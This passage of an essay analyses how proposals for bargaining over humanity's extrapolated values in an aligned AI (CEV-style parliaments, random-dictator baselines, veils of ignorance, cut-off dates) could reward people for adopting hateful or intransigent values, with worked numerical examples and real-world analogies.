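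### Yudkowsky's numbers

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in his 2023 note on the Arbital page. He supposes that 1% of people would sincerely prefer to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. If everyone else would choose Heaven, the other 99% expect the draw to be worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

The others value getting nothing at 0 and the random draw at less than 0, so they would accept nothing to avoid it. The 1% can therefore demand that the AI use every resource their way. Yudkowsky concluded that this was more than enough reason not to use the random-dictator baseline.

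His calculation shows the most that the 99% would concede. Their actual concession depends on the bargaining rule, and at these odds they do much better under Nash's rule with weights by head count. Suppose the 1% would be as happy to own everything, harming nobody, as to create Hell. They expect 0.01 from the draw and the others expect −0.01, while a deal has 1 to divide, so the surplus is 1. With 1% of the weight, the 1% get 1% of the surplus on top of their 0.01, which gives them 2% of all resources. That is double what they would get without their spite, but far less than the whole future.

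The surplus grows with the harm, however. If the spiteful group is a fraction *w* of the population and Hell is *h* times as bad as Heaven is good, the same calculation gives it

*w* + *w*²*h*

of all resources, until it has everything. A group of 1% gets 11% if Hell is 1,000 times as bad, and takes everything if Hell is 9,900 times as bad. One spiteful person among eight billion would need a Hell about 6 × 10¹⁹ times as bad. Cederborg's lesser punishment already comes to 10³⁰ years of torment for each heretic, so someone who cared equally about every one of those years might face a ratio that large.

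### Hatred adopted for gain

Cederborg and Yudkowsky both describe people who hate sincerely. But if sincere hatred wins a better bargain, people have a reason to become sincerely hateful. In the example of two equal groups with 100 units, each group expects 50 from the random draw. Now suppose B's members come to hate A's members. If B wins the draw, it will have the AI hurt A, which is as bad for A as having *h* units would be good. A now expects 50 − *h*/2 from the draw, B still expects 50, and the Nash solution gives B 50 + *h*/4 units. B therefore gets 75 units when *h* is 100 and all 100 units when *h* is 200.

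B's members have gained by their original values, as long as they still want the units. Cederborg's fanatics are rewarded with other people's suffering, which they may not have wanted before they became fanatics. But in a reply to commenters on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he also describes Steve, who wants everyone else punished but will accept something harmless instead, such as extra resources or an extra say over distant galaxies. The more hateful Steve is, the larger his bonus. Anyone who plans to profit from hatred, or to instil it in followers, would want the resulting values to be like Steve's.

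Hatred is also harder to deter than a floor. Two groups with floors of 60 end up with nothing, so a group that faces a hardened opponent does better by staying flexible. With hatred, if A would hurt B as badly as losing 200 units and B stays tolerant, A gets everything. If B learns to hate A equally, both are back at 50. Each group therefore does better by hating, whatever the other does. Mutual hatred leaves both groups no worse off by their original values, so nothing discourages them from starting. A threatened group's only other defence is to care less about what the threat would harm, since the size of the threat depends on how much its victims would suffer by their own values. This would give people a reason to care less about what happens to their children.

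### How common and how bad the threat would be

One commenter on Cederborg's essay expected the problem to matter little, because true fanatics are rare and minds designed for welfare might be capable of about as much happiness as suffering, unlike evolved minds, whose worst suffering far exceeds their greatest happiness. Under the formula, this is right when both conditions hold. If 1% of people are spiteful and Hell is only as bad as Heaven is good, they get 1.01% of resources. But if half of the people are spiteful, they get 75%, even if happiness and suffering are still evenly matched. Fanatics may also be rare today partly because fanaticism has never been rewarded with a share of the whole future.

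The same commenter guessed that no human would remain a fanatic of this kind after reflection. Cederborg answered that the bonus goes to whoever is most determined to hurt others, so removing religious fanatics would only pass it to someone else. No one would receive it if reflection cured everyone of wanting to harm others, but that is a lot to expect, particularly of people who knowingly chose their hatred and approve of it.

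Others objected that the example relies on unbounded utilities. Cederborg agreed that the heretics would not accept the lesser punishment if it were already close to the worst outcome their utility functions allowed. He doubted that it would be, because a heretic must be able to understand the lesser punishment, whereas an AI could design a maximum punishment beyond anyone's understanding. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would not help, since the Nash solution is unaffected by changes of unit. A limit on utilities helps only if it makes the worst outcome's disutility small relative to the best outcome's utility.

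He also rejected a comparison with Pascal's mugging, the puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss determines what someone does. A chance of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is not tiny. The comparison fits better if only one person among billions is spiteful. A designer who ignored such tiny chances would defeat lone haters but not organised movements.

### Dropping the draw

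The simplest fix is to drop the assumption that a random vote will decide the outcome if bargaining fails. This takes away the threat a small hateful group could use, along with that of every other minority. As Cederborg notes, any solid majority, even one of 51%, could then do as it liked again.

Under a majority rule, groups can also benefit from a different kind of stubbornness. Suppose three equal groups divide 90 units and any two can outvote the third. If A and B agree to take 45 each, C can offer A 60, B can outbid C, and no deal is safe. Each group might therefore expect 30 on average. If the members of A and B come to care so much about standing together that no offer from C tempts them, they keep 45 each, so each group gains 15 units by adopting unshakeable loyalty to the coalition. Cederborg thinks that solid majorities could be especially important if many people turned out to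 value sharing the majority's values for its own sake. A majority rule would give people a reason to adopt that value.

### Leaving hateful people out

The commenter who thought fanatics were rare also suggested excluding them. Excluding people usually makes it harder to agree on what an AI should do, and might lead to war, but he thought fanatics were unpopular enough to justify an exception. People who foresaw the exclusion would have a strong reason not to become hateful, but also a reason to get their enemies classed as fanatics.

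Yudkowsky's Arbital page describes a similar filter as a fallback. The AI would first work out what everyone's extrapolated volition recommends, and the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors would approve or reject the result. If it rejected the result, the AI would start again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated reasoning that would act alone, without concern for others, if it had unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated volition rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down safely. Yudkowsky argued that the people left out could hardly complain, since they would have treated others the same way.

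The filter only partly protects against people adopting hateful values. It is used only if the contributors find the first result too horrible, and they might not reject one that gave a hateful 1% of the population twice their fair share. It would also let through a group that cares about everyone's welfare but will not share a holy site. Yudkowsky would have the AI delete any worry about the contributors' check from the people it extrapolates, so that they do not adjust their wishes to pass it. But people may have adopted values for the sake of the bargain years before the extrapolation, and deleting worries about the check would not remove those values.

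### The world without the AI

Another repair is to set the no-agreement outcome to what would have happened if nobody had built the AI. Hateful people then have much less to threaten with, because they could hurt others only by ordinary human means. But almost everything the AI could provide becomes surplus, and a group can gain more from adopting a floor when the surplus is large. Suppose A and B would have 10 units each without the AI, and the AI gives them 100 to divide. Flexible groups get 50 each. If B adopts a floor of 80, its share is (100 − 10 + 80)/2 = 85, a gain of 35 units. A higher floor could raise the gain to 40, nearly as much as when a failed bargain leaves both sides with nothing.

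Measuring gains from the world without the AI also brings military power into the bargain. A commenter on Cederborg's 2023 essay observed that strong parties compare any deal with what they could take by force, so they will not accept much that favours the weak. This baseline therefore gives people a reason to arm as well as a reason to adopt more intransigent values. Still, governments will compare any deal with this baseline when they decide whether to let the project go ahead.

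Some proposals combine this starting point with the random draw. The delegates still bargain as if one of them will dictate, but the dictator may choose only a Pareto improvement, which makes some people better off and nobody worse off. The dictator therefore cannot hurt heretics, because that would leave them worse off than without the AI. This works well between two groups that care only about units. Whichever group wins the draw takes 90 of the 100 units and leaves the other its 10, so both expect 50, and hatred does not change those shares.

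Requiring an agreement to leave everyone at least as well off as no agreement can rule out every option when people care strongly about how others are treated. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that, for billions of people, no possible action is a Pareto improvement, including doing nothing. The same problem can arise with only two people. Suppose Bob would rather have no AI than one that neglects its duty to punish Dave, and Dave would rather have no AI than be punished. Nothing the AI could do would leave both of them at least as well off as having no AI would.

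Defenders of the rule can point to the huge number of possible deals and to the chance that reflection would soften Bob, but more options do not help if one person insists on exactly what another rejects. This can happen even when neither demand is cruel. Two people might want the AI to restore the same ruined temple to different forms, and each might prefer no AI to the wrong temple, which leaves them nothing to agree on. Cederborg's conclusion that such people exist is an untested claim about psychology, but the rule fails if there is even one such pair among billions of people.

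Even where some Pareto improvements exist, the rule rewards stubbornness heavily. If B would rather have no AI than a share below 80, every permitted option gives B at least 80. B gets 80 if A wins the draw and 90 if B wins, so B expects 85 units instead of 50. The veto that protects people from cruelty also rewards them for being hard to satisfy, and it gives the largest reward to those whose demands others can only just meet.

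### Ignoring what people want done to others

Cederborg's own fix, proposed in 2023, keeps the draw but changes which preferences count. The AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if it reflects concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule protects everyone else in the group. Because the AI ignores the fanatics' wish for the maximum punishment, their delegates can no longer threaten the heretics with it, and the heretics have no reason to accept the lesser punishment.

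He later described a case that shows a drawback of the rule. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, the AI could change him without side effects, and nobody disagrees about anything else. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, but one that gives him a say over preferences about himself would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no design can both do what a group wants and give each member this kind of influence, and he chooses the influence. In this case the rest of humanity gives up a mild wish, but people who sincerely believe that justice requires punishing murderers would give up more, because the rule ignores that belief unless the murderers approve.

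The rule removes the incentive to adopt hatred, but people could still gain by adopting other intransigent values. A floor of 80 units still counts, because it is a preference about land or energy. The exception for concern could also be exploited. A persecutor who thinks that suffering purifies the soul might claim to want it for Steve's own good, and a movement could teach its children that kind of stern love instead of hatred. Extrapolation would correct a false belief about the afterlife, but it might not change the view that a life without hardship is worth less. Designers would need a definition of well-being strict enough to exclude such views, but that definition would take sides in a moral dispute that the parliament was supposed to settle.

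The rule also fails to protect people who do not yet exist, such as the minds tormented in Cederborg's lesser punishment, because it covers only the people whose values the AI extrapolates. Someone could hurt Steve by wanting the AI to create such minds, without having any preference that refers to Steve. Cederborg calls the influence that the rule gives people necessary for safety but far from sufficient, and he admits that many cases would be unclear.

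### Equal shares with trade

If the delegates fail to agree, the AI could instead give each person an equal share of all resources to use as they choose. Suppose groups A and B would then hold 50 units each, and trade would raise the total to 120 because, for example, one prizes coastline and the other farmland. The surplus is 20, and honest bargaining gives each group 60.

Now B adopts a floor of 65, so its members would rather keep their 50 units without trading than accept less. B's share becomes (120 − 50 + 65)/2 = 67.5, and A gets 52.5. B gains 7.5 units, compared with the 40 it gained from a floor of 80 when failure left both with nothing. Because A can always fall back on 50, B can get at most 70, so no floor can gain B more than 10 units. If B merely counts a share of 65 as no better than 50, lotteries remove even this gain, as before.

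The game between the groups is still Chicken, but with much lower stakes. If both adopt a floor of 65, they need 130 units between them, so trade fails and each keeps 50. If neither group can see what the other will do, in equilibrium each hardens with probability 0.75, compared with 0.6 when failure left them with nothing, because failure is now less of a deterrent. But each group still expects about 54 of the 60 units it would get if both stayed flexible, compared with 32 of 50 before.

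The table applies the no-agreement outcomes to this example, in which two flexible groups always get 60 units each. It again uses 10 units each for the world without the AI.

| If bargaining fails | What A and B get without a deal | The most B can get with a floor | What B gains from hatred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 0 and 0 | 120 | Nothing |
| The world goes on without the AI | 10 and 10 | 110 | Half of the harm it could do to A by ordinary means |
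| One group, drawn by lot, decides everything | 50 and 50 on average | 70 | A quarter of the harm it could do to A with the AI's help |
| Each keeps an equal share and cannot use it to harm the other | 50 and 50 | 70 | Nothing |

Equal shares limit floors as well as the random draw does, without the gamble that makes cautious people easy to exploit. But they are hard on sincere holdouts. A group that needs 80 units to live by its values can never get more than 70, so it refuses to trade and lives on 50. Equal shares work even less well for a holy site, because nobody can usefully cut it in half.

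People who hold power now may also object. A commenter on the Arbital page argued that giving everybody equal weight would sharply reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which is a poor way to persuade them not to fight. He thought losing influence would matter little to people who just want happy, normal lives, because an AI would make everyone so much richer. But many people also care about the rest of the world, and their wishes for it compete with everyone else's.

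### Harm from inside one's own share

The limit of 70 units holds only if B cannot use its share against A. If B could use its 50 units to do something A would find as bad as losing 20, A would have the equivalent of 30 without a deal. B's share of the 120 would then rise from 60 to 70, even without a floor. If the harm were as bad as losing 100 units, B would get 110. Equal shares without protection against such harm can therefore be as dangerous as the random draw.

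Because the AI would hand out the shares, it could refuse to carry out attacks on other people or their property. It could also apply Cederborg's rule to how each person uses a share, so that nobody could use their units to act on someone else without consent. Harm that happens entirely inside B's half is harder to prevent. If A cares about minds that B creates there, B can threaten to make them suffer, as in the lesser punishment in Cederborg's thought experiment. To prevent this, the AI would also have to refuse to create minds for the purpose of tormenting them, even where no living person is the target.

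Designers also have to decide who has the right to stop whom, and either choice can reward adopted values. Suppose that A minds factory farms in B's half as much as losing 10 units, and that the no-agreement outcome lets B run them. If B's members have no interest in farming, each group gets 60 units. If they come to enjoy it as much as having 4 extra units, they will farm unless A compensates them for stopping, and the Nash solution gives B 67 units, which rewards B for acquiring a harmful taste. Suppose instead that A may forbid the farms and that B enjoys farming as much as having 10 extra units. If A's members don't mind the farms, each group gets 60 units. If they come to mind them as much as losing 4 units, B has to give A units in exchange for permission, and A gets 67, which rewards A for taking offence.

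When such a conflict is over how to treat a person, Cederborg's rule settles it by letting that person decide. Farm animals and newly created minds cannot decide for themselves, so before the bargaining starts somebody has to decide how much protection they get. The parliament was meant to spare programmers that kind of judgement. Unless something prevents it, whoever makes the judgement will also know which side each answer favours.

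## Set weights and rules behind a veil of ignorance

One remedy is to have people choose the weights, the no-agreement outcome and the bargaining rule behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will turn out to be or which values they will hold. The designers would then lock those choices before the AI reads anyone's values.

John Rawls, who named the veil of ignorance, argued for it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) partly by discussing a bargain that depends only on the parties' tastes. In the example, which comes from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, Matthew and Luke must divide up the evenings on which each may play music. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather have both of them play at once than have silence. Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Failing to agree therefore hurts Luke more, and Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17. If Matthew were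 a jazz drummer who did not care whether Luke played, and Luke a violinist who played sonatas, the same analysis would let Matthew play whenever he liked. Rawls concluded that bargaining theory cannot tell us what is fair if it takes everyone's preferences as given. He denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a conception of justice at all. In a later restatement, quoted in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), he added that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

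### How the versions differ

Behind Rawls's veil, people do not know their social position, talents, idea of a good life, attitude to risk or generation. They do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology. Rawls observes that no one can hold out for principles that favour him, because he cannot tell which principles those are. People therefore have no basis for bargaining, but they still need a way to choose principles.

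*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975) restates a model that Harsanyi published in 1953 and 1955, before Rawls's book. The model hides much less from the chooser than Rawls's does. The chooser knows what everybody wants and assumes a 1/*n* chance of becoming each of the *n* members of society, with that member's tastes. A rational chooser then picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is also the one with the highest average utility.

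Suppose a Northern creed with 60 members and a Southern creed with 40 both claim a holy site that they cannot share. Everyone wants it equally badly, and neither creed gets it unless they agree. Harsanyi's chooser has a 60% chance of being a Northerner, so the Northern creed gets the site for certain.

Rawls's people are more cautious. They judge each arrangement by the worst position they might end up in, a rule called maximin. They would toss a fair coin for the site, because any other lottery leaves one creed with less than an even chance. Harsanyi thought the rule absurd because someone offered a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job in case the plane there crashed. In his view, following maximin behind the veil amounts to being almost certain that one will be the worst-off person in society, and nothing justifies that near-certainty.

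The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant found a rule that lies between these two. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, has the chooser maximise the expected logarithm of utility, where the expectation is over who they might be. This is the Nash solution, with each person's weight equal to the chance of being that person. If the Northern creed gets the site with probability *p*, the chooser maximises

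0.6 log *p* + 0.4 log(1 − *p*),

which is largest at *p* = 0.6, so the creeds enter a lottery with odds of 60 to 40. Garrabrant's argument for the rule is that some way of rescaling people's utilities makes adding them up and protecting the worst-off recommend the same thing. Here the rescaling divides Northerners' utilities by 0.6 and Southerners' by 0.4. Everyone then expects exactly 1 from the lottery. No other lottery gives a higher average, and every other lottery leaves one creed below 1.

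Each way of choosing rewards a different change in values. If Southerners came to care twice as much about the site, Harsanyi's chooser would give it to them, since 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6. Under Garrabrant's rule this would change nothing, since the Nash solution is unaffected by changes of unit, but it does reward floors. Maximin applied to people's satisfaction rewards being very hard to please. Garrabrant's example is Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything so much that an egalitarian would spend almost all resources on cheering him up slightly. Rawls avoids this problem by counting what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than satisfaction.

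David Gauthier, a philosopher who wanted to derive morality from rational bargaining, constrained the starting point of the bargain instead of hiding who people are. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects starting from either the outcome of non-cooperative interaction or the one the parties' threats would produce. He requires a starting point at which nobody has bettered themselves by worsening someone else's situation. Crawl Across the Ocean's *Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes his example of someone who seizes the products of another person's labour and then proposes a deal. The victim may be compelled to accept but will not comply voluntarily. Gauthier's rule would stop a group from profiting by hatred, since its threats could not lower the other side's no-agreement outcome. But a group that refuses any share below 80 units leaves the others no worse off than if they had never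 dealt with it, so his rule permits floors.

### The procedure

A design that borrows from all four would work roughly as follows.

1. The designers name a date, already past, and say that the number of people in each group on that date will settle the weights.
2. They set up a reasoner that knows general facts about people and societies but does not know whom it represents, what that person values or how many people hold each value.
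3. The reasoner chooses the weights, the no-agreement outcome and the bargaining rule, including whether the rule allows lotteries.
4. The designers publish these choices and lock them.
5. The AI works out everyone's extrapolated volition, and the delegates bargain under the locked rules.

The reasoner could be a group of people, a set of simulated delegates or a single program. Rawls thought one reasoner would be enough, since people who all lack the same information will find the same arguments convincing. He also thought anyone could reason this way at any time by using only arguments that would make sense without the information the veil hides. That is hard for a programmer or a minister who knows what they believe. A program could actually lack the information, and the designers could test it by swapping the names and customs of two groups and checking that its answer stays the same.

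The second step raises an old objection, that nobody can choose principles without some purposes of their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls answers that people can know they will need primary goods whatever their purposes are. A reasoner in value bargaining could similarly assume that the person it represents wants more land and energy. But that assumption covers little of what matters to somebody who wants a holy site left alone or an end to factory farming, so the reasoner might choose rules that serve them badly.

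The designers could use Harsanyi's thinner veil, which lets the reasoner see everyone's values. According to the encyclopedia, Rawls objects that the resulting principles would reflect whatever desires existing institutions have produced, including racial prejudice in a segregated society. The objection is even stronger when people adopt values strategically, because a movement that hardens its members' values before the deliberation would influence the choice of rules as well as the bargain that follows.

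### Hiding how common each value is

Even a reasoner that knows nothing about its own person may choose differently if it knows how common each value is. Suppose it must decide whether people may run factory farms if bargaining fails. Anyone who enjoys farming gains as much as they would from 4 extra units, and anyone who minds loses as much as 10. If the reasoner knows that 5% of people mind, permission is worth

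0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 = 3.3

units on average, and it permits the farms. If it does not know the proportion and treats the two attitudes as equally likely, permission is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, and it forbids them.

The answer changes when two-sevenths of people, or about 29%, mind the farms. A movement that knew the reasoner would see the figures would have good reason to recruit up to that share beforehand. Hiding the figures removes this incentive only if the no-agreement outcome cannot depend on them later. Otherwise the reasoner would do better on average by permitting farms unless more than two-sevenths of people turn out to mind, and the movement would again have reason to recruit. But if such conditional rules are barred and only 5% of people mind, everyone loses 3.3 units on average by the reasoner's own calculation.

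Treating the two attitudes as equally likely is also not fully neutral, because the probabilities depend on how the attitudes are listed. Given a list with three ways of enjoying farms and one of minding them, the reasoner would put the chance of minding at a quarter and permit the farms. Rawls distrusted probabilities with no evidence behind them. Harsanyi replied that they are unavoidable, since anyone who must bet for or against an election candidate implicitly assigns a probability to that candidate winning. Stefánsson (2019) shows that this disagreement affects the result. If people behind the veil dislike unknown chances more than known ones, as most people do, the argument supports a kind of egalitarianism instead of Harsanyi's averages. Hiding how common each value is would then make the reasoner favour equality more.

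### Who counts, and when the count closes

Harsanyi's assumption that you have an equal chance of being anyone can also be read as a moral principle that everyone's interests start with the same weight. But equal weight per person rewards groups for having more people. In the example of 100 units, a flexible group with a tenth of the population gets 10. If it grows tenfold while everyone else's numbers stay the same, it has 53% of the total weight and gets 53 units. To get the 82 units it would have gotten with a floor of 80, it would have to grow 41-fold. Growing that much by having children would take generations, but a group of digital minds could copy itself as fast as it could get the hardware.

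Growth benefits only people who care about what their movement achieves. Suppose 100 people share 100 units equally, and a movement of ten of them grows to a hundred while the other 90 people remain outside it. Everyone's personal share, including the members', falls from 1 unit to about half a unit. But the movement now directs about 53 units, up from 10, towards whatever its members agree on, such as temples.

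How much a creed gains by growing also depends on how the reasoner chooses. The table shows what happens to the holy site if the Southern creed doubles from 40 members to 80 while the Northern creed stays at 60.

| How the reasoner chooses | Northern creed's chance before | Northern creed's chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 100% | 0% |
| Nash solution weighted by head count | 60% | 43% |
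| Best worst case | 50% | 50% |

Fixing the count at a past date prevents groups from gaining weight by growing in number. Each person alive on that date would have one unit of weight, which any later copies or descendants would share. A group that started with a tenth of the total would still have a tenth after copying itself tenfold. Counting identical copies as one person would not be enough, because a group could make each copy slightly different. Garrabrant doubts that an equal chance of being anyone makes sense, since the many people one could be exist "to different extents", especially once future people count.

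The date disadvantages people born after it, particularly those in large families that did not grow to gain an advantage. A reasoner that knew it represented somebody already alive would have no reason to object. Rawls noticed the same flaw in his own scheme, where people who know they are contemporaries can refuse to save anything for later generations. He repaired it by changing the parties' motives and adding a further constraint. The designers could instead hide from the reasoner whether its person is born before or after the date. But a reasoner with an equal chance of being anyone who will ever live would give full weight to everyone born later, and groups would again gain by growing.

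A compromise is to reserve part of the weight for people who come later. If the reserve is 20% and those people share it equally, a group with a tenth of today's population is certain of 8% of the weight and can never have more than 28%, however fast it grows. This gives the children of sincere large families some say and limits what a group can gain by growing.

Closing the count does not stop a group from gaining weight through conversion. If the group that began with a tenth of the population converts another tenth, it has 20% of the weight, because its converts were already on the list. Attaching a weight to each creed instead of each person would prevent this, but someone would have to know the creeds to assign the weights.

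### What fixed weights leave open

Even with no change in numbers, a group can still gain by hardening its values. Suppose the reasoner has locked equal weights for groups A and B, a no-agreement outcome in which both get nothing, and the Nash solution without lotteries. Let *u*(*x*) be B's utility from *x* units. The delegates must maximise

(100 − *x*)^½ (*u*(*x*) − *u*(0))^½.

If B adopts a floor of 80, *u*(*x*) − *u*(0) falls from *x* to *x* − 80 for any share *x* above the floor, and B's share rises from 50 units to 90, as it did without the veil. The exponents are still one half, and B would still get no units if bargaining failed. The reasoner fixed the outcome of failed bargaining, but B's own values determine how much better any given share is than that outcome.

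Choosing other weights does not remove the incentive to adopt intransigent values. Weights apply only to the units above the floor, so a group with weight *w* gains 1 − *w* units for each unit it adds to its floor. Groups with smaller weights therefore gain more by raising their floors.

*Justice as Optimific Bargaining* answers Rawls by keeping the Nash solution and having rational agents choose the no-agreement outcomes as rights, so that bargaining power is equal. Such rights would remove the advantage of making threats. But, as with equal shares, adopting a floor would still gain an agent part of any surplus from trade.

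The reasoner could close this route by locking in a rule that ignores floors. It knows from the laws of psychology that people tend to adopt values that are rewarded. Rawls also has the parties prefer principles that people come to want to follow by living under them. A rule that teaches people to refuse compromise weakens its own support.

### Whether the reasoner would favour intense values

The reasoner might still decide to honour floors, because it could turn out to represent a sincere holdout. Harsanyi would probably not object, since he argued that a just society may give priority for a university place to someone who wants it very badly, as shown by the risks they would take to get it. Ignoring how much people care would also leave minorities unprotected from a majority that mildly wished to hurt them, as the median rule does.

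The strength of that argument depends on how many people would adopt floors for advantage. Suppose there are two equally large groups, each with a 10% chance of sincerely holding a floor of 80. A holdout group values 90 units as much as anyone else would, but 50 units are worth nothing to it. If the rule gives each group 50 units whatever its values, a group can expect 45 on average, since one in ten gets nothing it wants. If the rule honours floors and nobody adopts one for advantage, the groups together get the full value of the 100 units unless both are holdouts, which happens 1% of the time. Each group then expects 49.5, so the reasoner would honour floors.

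But once the rule honours floors, flexible groups have a reason to adopt them. If neither group can see what the other will do, and adopting a floor carries no penalty, in equilibrium each has a floor with probability 0.8. Both then have floors 64% of the time, in which case neither gets anything. Each group can expect only 18 units, judged by its original values, so the reasoner would do much better to choose a rule that ignores floors and expect 45 units. Sincere holdouts also lose, since the rule meant to help them is now worth 18 units to them instead of 81.

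A reasoner that foresaw this would honour floors only if it expected fewer than about 32% of groups to have one, counting the sincere 10%, or if sincere holdouts cared enough. Adopting values is slow and difficult, so the share with floors could be lower than at the equilibrium. At the equilibrium, 90 units would have to be worth more than sixteen times as much to a sincere holdout as to a flexible group. This assumes that the reasoner judges adopters by their original values. Harsanyi's chooser takes people's wants as they stand, so would give full weight to zeal acquired for the sake of the bargain and find honouring floors more attractive as people became more zealous.

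If the AI could honour sincere floors and ignore adopted ones, a group would gain nothing by adopting a floor and could expect 49.5 units. Behind the veil, this rule would beat ignoring every floor by 4.5 units and honouring every floor by 31.5.

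## Disregard values adopted because of the scheme

To honour sincere floors and ignore adopted ones, the AI has to consider more than what people want now. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, found that liars still gain when the no-agreement outcome comes from outside the bargain. *Lying in negotiations: a maximally bad problem* shows that a liar who knows an honest opponent's utilities can pick whichever outcome they like best among those the no-agreement outcome allows. Someone who adopts values can do the same, as far as they can control what they come to want.

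A sincere floor and one adopted because of the scheme look the same today, so a designer can have the AI consider how each came about.

### Three ways to use the history

The simplest method is to set a cut-off date. The AI picks a date before anyone had reason to expect the bargain, works out what each person valued then, and gives the extrapolated version of those values to the delegate. Later changes in what people value don't affect the bargain.

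The other two come from the 2011 discussion *CEV-inspired models*. One participant had suggested considering the causal origins of people's values, and someone replied that this goes too far, since evolution is one of those origins. Human toughness may have evolved because it won better bargains, and an AI that removed everything with such a history would leave little behind. The person replying proposed cancelling only the effect of decisions that people made because they expected them to influence this particular bargain. An AI that filters by cause starts from a person's present values, finds the part that exists because somebody expected it to help in the bargain, and removes it. If B's members would have had a floor of 30 anyway and raised it to 80 to gain an advantage, the AI uses 30, and B gets 65 units instead of 90.

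A further comment in the thread described an "easy" way to do this. The AI would work out what would have happened if everyone had believed it would use a rule that doesn't reward lying, such as random dictatorship. It would then apply an efficient rule to the values people have in that imaginary history. Under this counterfactual-announcement rule, the AI never has to examine anyone's motives.

Some notation shows how the methods are related. Let *g* be what a person believes about how their share depends on their values, and let *V*(*g*) be the values they end up with. *V*(0) is what they would end up with if they believed that nothing they came to value would affect their share. Strategic adoption is whatever makes *V*(*g*) different from *V*(0). Filtering by cause starts from *V*(*g*) and subtracts the difference, one person at a time. The counterfactual rule estimates *V*(0) directly,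 by replaying history for everybody at once. A cut-off date replaces *V*(0) with the values a person had before they held any belief *g*.

### Anticipation and the date

A cut-off date works only if people did not anticipate the scheme, but such schemes have been public since Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. Hibbard (2005) complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that the proposal discounted the politics that would come before a superintelligence. By 2011, participants in *CEV-inspired models* were discussing how to gain by changing one's own utility function.

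Few people in those years took the idea seriously enough to act on it. If a group thought there was a 1% chance that an AI would one day read its values and bargain over them, a floor of 80 was worth only 0.4 units to it. At a 50% chance, the same floor is worth 20 units. If adopting the floor takes effort and breaks friendships that the group values at 2 units in total, doing so is worthwhile once the chance passes 5%. The designers would therefore want the latest date at which almost nobody put the chance that high. Each year they wait to choose it, the evidence about who believed what becomes harder to recover.

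Resettlement programmes already use such dates. When a World Bank-financed project displaces people, the Bank's 2001 policy on involuntary resettlement requires the borrower to take a census, partly to discourage people from moving in to claim compensation. The cut-off date is normally the start of the census, and the borrower owes nothing to anyone who occupies the area later. The borrower can set an earlier date, when it marks out the project area, but only if it publicises the boundaries. Publicity after the cut-off date does no harm, because newcomers learn that they will get nothing. But people who hear rumours of the project and move in before that date can still qualify for compensation.

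The rule also harms people who were not gaming it. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 on farmers in the path of an oil pipeline in Uganda, where a similar cutoff date applied. Many waited years for payment after the project had valued their land, and they received no compensation for what they built in the meantime.

A United Nations carbon credit scheme used historical records only to limit what factories could claim. Factories in developing countries that made the refrigerant HCFC-22 could earn credits by destroying a by-product, HFC-23, which the scheme counted as 11,700 times as harmful to the climate as carbon dioxide. Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that a factory could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. To try to prevent abuse, the scheme gave credits only to factories that had run for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, and only for output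 up to their historical maximum.

Factories could still vary how much HFC-23 they generated below the limit. Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that two of them had generated less when they could not claim credits than when they could. In 2015, he and Anja Kollmuss found that under a sister scheme in Russia, all the projects destroying HFC-23 and a second gas had raised their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the increase.

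A value bargain would have the same weakness if the AI honoured any floor up to the strictest one that a tradition held on the cutoff date, since lapsed members could return to full strictness and gain from it. Using each person's own past values prevents this. But while a regulator can put a meter on a factory, the AI would have to infer what billions of people wanted in 2004 from fading memories and incomplete records.

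### Changes of heart and later births

People also change their values for good reasons. Someone who ate meat without a thought in 2004 may have become a vegan in 2015 after visiting a slaughterhouse. A strict cutoff date can still account for this because the AI extrapolates the old values. If the change came from learning something, the extrapolated meat-eater of 2004 would learn it too and reach the same view. A parent's love for a daughter born in 2010 would also be included, since almost anyone told in 2004 that they would have a daughter would want her to do well. The date does exclude changes that better knowledge would not have produced, such as a conversion that depended on falling in love with a believer.

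The AI can't reliably recover those changes by asking the earlier self to approve them, because the earlier self benefits from strategic adoption. B's members valued every unit in 2004, but if the AI asked them then whether their later floor of 80 should count, they would say yes, because it raises their share from 50 to 90. The AI can use the earlier self's values but has to ignore its opinion on which later values to admit.

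A cutoff date also preserves demands that people have outgrown. Suppose B had a sincere floor of 80 in 2004 but has since come to value every unit. The AI would still give B 90 units and A 10. Designers could let people drop floors after the date but not add them, in which case B would get 50. But that rule would penalise people for dropping floors. Parents who still believe in the floor would see that the family would lose 40 units if their children dropped it, and would have a reason to prevent that.

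Some people had no values on the cutoff date. More than a third of the people alive in 2026 were born after Yudkowsky's essay appeared, and the AI needs some way to represent them.

- It could use what their parents valued in 2004, which would represent a woman who left her parents' sect by the sect.
- It could use their own present values in full, which lets parents profit by raising them to be uncompromising.
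- It could count what they want but ignore any floors, so that they get a proportional share of a kind they like. Parents then gain nothing by instilling floors, and sincere holdouts born after the date lose what older ones keep.

The last option seems the least bad, but it makes the treatment of a conviction depend on when the person was born. That is hard to defend to a 20-year-old holdout whose 30-year-old brother believes the same things.

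### Tracing a value to its cause

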